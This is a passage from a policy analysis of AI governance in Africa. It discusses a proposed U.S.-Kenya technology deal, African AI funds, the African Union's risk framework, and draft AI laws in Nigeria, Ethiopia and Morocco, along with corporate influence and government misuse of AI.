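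Dependence on one supplier is a harder problem. Munga says that a partnership should build local capabilities without "new dependencies or technology lock-in", and leaves the solution to the design of the deal. Yet four months earlier, Sharma and Munga warned that relying on foreign infrastructure, cloud platforms and proprietary models raises costs and threatens a country's resilience and autonomy. A deal intended to sell the full American stack seems to encourage such reliance.

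The two positions are partly compatible. Sharma and Munga accepted that some dependence is inevitable, and Chinese companies already dominate Africa's digital infrastructure, so an American alternative could leave Kenya less dependent on any one country. This works only if Kenya stays free to buy from both China and the United States, and parts of the June framework would make that harder. Munga suggests that Kenya might join Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains whose members commit to protecting sensitive technologies, and that the deal could spread American technology and governance frameworks across East Africa. *A U.S.–Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026), her two-page summary from July, advises Washington to "Frame for Nairobi, not Beijing" by stressing development and affordability. That is sensible diplomacy, but it would change how the United States presents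 the deal more than what it wants from it.

Kenya could reduce the risk by negotiating terms that let customers move their data and models to another provider and let the government decide who uses subsidised machines, as India's does. Munga's framework includes matched American and Kenyan investment and work on local-language models, both of which would help, but it has no specific terms on switching suppliers or controlling access. Without them, the June proposal does not meet the standard she and Sharma set in February.

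### The $60 billion fund

Sharma and Munga also argued that governments should commit their own money before seeking outside help, and they named the Africa AI Fund as a way to pool it. Nine months after the Kigali summit, the $60 billion fund remained "largely on paper", according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). The summit's declaration had set no binding formula for contributions, no public timetable, and no division of the funding among governments, development banks and private investors. Many of the governments that signed it also had little money to contribute. Public debt across the continent averaged 66 per cent of GDP in 2024, and more than twenty countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it.

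In July 2026 Munga wrote that the fund was "yet to take off". Neither Smart Africa nor the AU appears to have announced a launch since then, but the Africa AI Council, which is supposed to oversee the fund, now has a working group on investment. Even at its full size, the fund would be smaller than Africa's annual infrastructure financing gap, which the African Development Bank puts at $68 billion to $100 billion.

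A separate scheme by the bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the AI 10 Billion Initiative, is closer to delivery. The partners launched it in Nairobi in February 2026 and met in October to plan the work, according to UNDP (2026). They aim to raise $1 billion a year for ten years from governments, development lenders and private investors, starting in five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. Spread evenly over twenty countries, that would be $50 million each per year, a twentieth of what Microsoft and G42 announced for Kenya alone. It could pay for preparing projects and smaller applications, such as advice to farmers in their own languages, but not for many large data centres. The $10 billion is a target, and most of the money has to come from investors the partners are still inviting to join.

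Other funds have similar names. In November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026). Enza Capital, a private investor in Nairobi, had raised about $21 million of a planned $60 million for its AI Africa Fund, according to Whitehead's *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund* (2026).

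Morocco's plan is closer to the domestic commitment that Sharma and Munga asked for. Its government plans to create a $256 million start-up fund so that the country develops AI at home instead of importing it, according to Whitehead's *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (2026). Few African governments could match that sum, and the poorest countries, which have the most to gain from pooling resources, would still need others to pay most of their share.

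## Risk, safety and the move towards binding law

If these funds and deals succeed, many more Africans will use AI, and more of them will face its harms. In its strategy, the African Union sorts the risks into four groups:

| Group | Risks the AU lists |
|---|---|
| Environment | Carbon emissions, heavy use of fresh water to cool data centres, electronic waste |
| AI systems | Bias and discrimination, loss of privacy |
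| Social structure | Wider gaps between men and women, lost jobs, unequal access to AI, threats to intellectual property |
| African values | Disinformation and hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence, misuse of indigenous knowledge |

The AU defines safety more narrowly, as cybersecurity. It calls AI systems safe and secure if intruders cannot get into them, no data leaks, and staff quickly find and contain any breach. This definition omits systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend, even with no intruder involved, which safety researchers also study. The AU does list wider threats, citing a British government paper: online fraud and abuse, synthetic media that weaken trust in public institutions, and dangers from AI in infrastructure and military equipment. It also warns that a system that wrongly predicts a conflict could help cause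 one, as each side arms in response to the other.

The strategy divides governance between the national and continental levels. Countries would have independent institutions to oversee AI, enforce standards and offer redress. They would also keep public registers of AI systems, the people each system may affect, and any incidents. The AU would develop model laws for governments to adapt. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems with significant effects on African societies.

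This board is the closest thing in the strategy to a body that can refuse applications from developers. But the AU does not say what would happen to a developer who ignored it, and foreign companies, which build the largest systems, would have little reason to apply to it.

Technical standards are one of the AU's action areas, but the strategy's section on safety names no standards and no body to write them. The section is more specific about research and meetings. The AU plans a centre of excellence to analyse threats to online life, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure, an expert group to assess AI's effect on peace and security, and an annual safety conference for governments, companies and international organisations. The strategy sets no date for the first conference.

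The expert group would also promote African participation in international talks, which is low. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, discuss talks held under a United Nations (UN) convention on conventional weapons about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Only 25 African states belong to the convention, 17 took part in its 2024 meetings, and the AU was absent. Yet armed drones are already common in African wars. Most are semi-autonomous, such as the Turkish models that Ethiopia and Mali have used, but the brief also cites a fully autonomous drone in Libya in 2020.

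### Risk in Munga's work

Munga and Quansah give safety three sentences in their 2025 survey. Participants in the Kigali dialogue named it as one of four governance issues, along with regional harmonisation, sovereign AI and an environment that favours innovation. They wanted the AU to set regional standards for responsible and transparent AI, and governments to use subsidiary legislation, the detailed rules that ministries and regulators issue under existing statutes. These rules are binding, so some participants were already asking for hard law in April 2025.

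In her April 2026 brief on infrastructure, Munga mentions risk mainly because she fears that "frontier technological risks", among other subjects, will distract international bodies from connectivity. But AI can still harm people without internet access, for instance when a government uses it to decide who receives a benefit.

Munga wrote more about risk that July, in an article on the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, had just launched in Geneva. The commission's forty members come from governments, companies and international organisations. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, is a co-chair, and the members include the AU's infrastructure commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. Munga sets out five issues for the commission: the AI divide, finance, governance, useful applications,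 and risks and harms.

Munga's account of the risks draws on the International AI Safety Report, which she advised, and the preliminary report of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The risks include disrupted labour markets, AI that advances faster than anyone can measure or govern it, and the concentration of AI development in a few countries. She points out that spreading AI more widely could deepen this concentration, because the spread relies on the same companies and infrastructure. Africans would then depend on models that exclude their languages.

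She also lists harms that are already increasing: the exploitation of data workers, state surveillance of government critics, and security incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She mentions each only briefly and gives no cases or figures. Unlike the AU's list, hers includes data workers and agents but omits environmental damage and weapons.

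Munga wants the commission to define practical responses to the opportunities and risks that the scientific panel identifies each year. A finding about AI-enabled fraud, for example, might lead to training for African cybersecurity agencies. The panel cannot tell governments what to do itself, because the General Assembly resolution that created it requires its annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts to be "non-prescriptive". The same resolution encourages UN agencies such as the ITU to take the panel's work into account when they help countries build capacity.

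This is a sensible division of labour, but the commission can only recommend. Its predecessor, the Broadband Commission, made more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years and still missed its target of getting everyone online. Munga concludes that advocacy does not always achieve its targets, yet she proposes no deadline or measure for judging the new commission.

She also doesn't mention the African scientific panel that governments promised in the Kigali declaration. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, see little new in that panel, since its role would largely match the UN panel's. An African panel could still study harms that a global report covers only briefly, such as the treatment of data workers in Nairobi.

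### From strategies to statutes

Munga writes in the same article that African countries are starting to see a need for hard law on AI. Her example is Nigeria, which she calls one of the first movers. She says Nigeria is developing a law to make AI ethical and safe, promote growth and protect individual rights, but she doesn't name the law.

She probably means the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill. Much of the bill's 78 pages deals with electronic contracts, digital signatures and paperless government, but it would also create a regulatory framework for AI, with four or five categories of system and different requirements for deploying each. It would cover providers both inside and outside Nigeria. Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, said in July 2026 that the bill was at its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's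 *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). By early December, no report of its passage or the president's assent seems to have appeared.

Nigerians have some protection in the meantime. Section 37 of the country's Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine, expressly including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the Act allows exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Godwin Agaba Ochube therefore overstates the gap in the law by arguing in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) that the Act governs what happens to data but not what AI systems do with it, leaving profiling and biased decisions largely beyond enforcement.

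Ochube's argument about enforcement has stronger support. Glory Chidera Madueke, in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), quotes the data protection commission's annual report for 2024. The commission found that many organisations ignored the requirement for a human decision-maker, a practice it called "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also suspected that many people had lost benefits without learning the real reason. Madueke therefore wants contracts that let the government inspect the AI systems it buys, and civil servants who know how to test them. Nigeria's national strategy already calls for an independent AI regulator. A new statute would do little for a rejected borrower if it were enforced no better than section 37.

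A study that Yilma and Wodajo summarise found that Worldcoin, a digital identity project based on biometric data, had breached Kenya's Data Protection Act several times. The study also found weaknesses in how institutions enforced the law, particularly on processing and deleting data.

Ethiopia and Morocco have draft AI laws too. Morocco had no AI strategy before its draft, which would create a regulatory agency. Ethiopia's would ban some uses of AI, set criminal penalties and define the regulatory powers of the Ethiopian AI Institute. The institute's mandate already includes developing and selling AI products, drafting national policy and helping the police with AI-enabled crime. Because it sells AI, the institute has an interest in treating its own products more leniently than its competitors', so it falls short of the independent overseer the AU asked for.

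South Africa is further from a statute because it is still drafting a policy. According to iAfrica, it published a draft and withdrew it in April 2026, after AI tools that helped write it generated fake citations. If legislation waits for the redraft, South Africans will not have an AI law until well after March 2027. The government, which was preparing to tell others how to use AI responsibly, could have caught the mistake by checking the references.

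### Strategies without law

Yilma and Wodajo argue that African governments will be "settling for less" than other regions if they do not follow their strategies with firmer rules. The European Union published its AI strategy in 2018 and used it as the starting point for the AI Act, but Yilma and Wodajo see no comparable path to legislation in the AU's text.

They think this is because the AU was preparing a position for the New York negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact more than a plan for governing AI in Africa. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, told ministers in Accra that the strategy and a related digital compact would serve as "advocacy instruments" in those negotiations. Most of the drafting took place in the few months before they ended.

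The speech is good evidence of one motive, though probably not the main one. The UN adopted its compact in September 2024, and a paper written only for those talks would not need a schedule running to 2030. The AU also lists developing model legislation among its actions, so it has a planned route to law but no deadline.

Yilma and Wodajo's point about imitation is harder to answer. The AU directs governments to best practices abroad and cites the EU's AI Act, a Canadian act and a British AI regulation. Canada has not enacted its bill, and Britain has not formally introduced a regulation. That leaves the European model, which Ethiopia's draft largely follows. In *AI regulation in Africa*, Yilma and Mutung'u argue that governments should instead base regulation on African realities.

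Munga shares part of this criticism. She presents the move to binding law as a response to a real need, and the officials in her survey warned against copying. But she and Quansah call the AU strategy the continent's anchor document, while Yilma and Wodajo hardly consider it a governance instrument. Her July article fits Yilma and Wodajo's view better than her own, because she uses the strategy there as a statement of African priorities to put before a UN body. She doesn't discuss what a good AI law would contain or whether Nigeria's bill is one.

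### Corporate terms

A law can still favour the companies it regulates. *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, published by Just Security in April 2026, blames governments' weakness towards foreign technology firms on the idea of "development". It argues that a government judging AI projects by whether they bring development cannot tell a good bargain from exploitation, since both bring investment and jobs.

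The article's main example is Nigeria. The country's AI strategy promises local solutions instead of "externally imposed models", but takes guidance from a Google report that recommends putting cloud services first in all government policy. Google sells cloud services, helped run the strategy workshop with Meta and Microsoft, and committed $2.1 million to carrying out the strategy.

The article also cites the treatment of Kenyans hired by Sama, an American outsourcing company. They labelled traumatic material for as little as $1.32 an hour, and doctors diagnosed more than 140 Sama workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. Just Security criticises the AU for ignoring such work and proposes specific duties in place of broad aims: the same pay as similar domestic jobs, mental health care, independent safety audits, and rules on where companies store African data.

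The case for these duties is stronger than the case against the word "development". Google's part in the Nigerian strategy is a conflict of interest whatever the government calls it. In the article's own historical example, South Africa has been trying to reform its copyright law since 2015, and the United States threatened to withdraw trade benefits worth $2.38 billion over the bill. Clearer wording would not have removed that threat. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* argues more convincingly that African governments mainly lack leverage over suppliers. It points out that they already make AI rules through data protection and conditions on who may sell to the state. A government that is a large customer does not need an AI statute to refuse a contract.

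The strategies are also less accommodating than the article suggests. The AU names protection for gig and platform workers as a possible gap in existing law but proposes no rule. iAfrica reports that draft policies from Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. Governments can evidently see this dependence as a problem and still accept the companies' money.

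Munga raises the exploitation of data workers and the concentration of AI in a few firms, but proposes no pay rule, audit or limit on what companies may demand. She values the commission's many private members chiefly because they could raise money and build markets for African AI, and doesn't ask whether they should help write guidance for their own industry. The article's call for binding rules on where data stays conflicts with her proposed deal between Kenya and the United States, which would free up cross-border digital services.

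### Governments as a source of harm

Tombe and Kilungu worry more about the state. During Kenya's protests against new taxes in 2024, organised networks of accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated pictures. Some showed protesters waving Russian flags, to suggest foreign interference. The government also shut down the internet, and Kenya's human rights commission recorded 82 detentions, with at least 29 people still missing in early 2025. In Ethiopia, a former state minister shared an AI-generated video in 2025 that urged the country to acquire the Eritrean port of Assab.

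These cases are stronger evidence that governments are unaccountable than that they misuse AI. The brief does not establish that Kenyan officials ran the accounts, and the man who posted the Ethiopian video had left office. The shutdown and detentions did not require AI. But a government that can do such things without consequences is unlikely to restrain its own use of AI, and more capable systems would make its critics easier to find.

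Tombe and Kilungu therefore want national oversight bodies that are independent of government. They say none of the kind the AU asked for exists yet. Kenya's task force, Mauritius's working group, and the national councils in Egypt and Zambia are all part of government and have limited powers to oversee it. Where a new body would cost too much, they would make an existing institution independent and give it the same job. CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, makes a similar point about Kenya's draft guidance on AI, arguing that rules that bind companies but exempt government and security agencies leave out some of the most important uses.

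Munga lists state surveillance among the growing harms, but in her July article she does not propose independent oversight. She assigns the problem to the ITU's commission, under its work on trust. The commission could publish advice on surveillance, but it is unlikely to challenge how governments treat their critics, because a president co-chairs it and several of its members are serving ministers.
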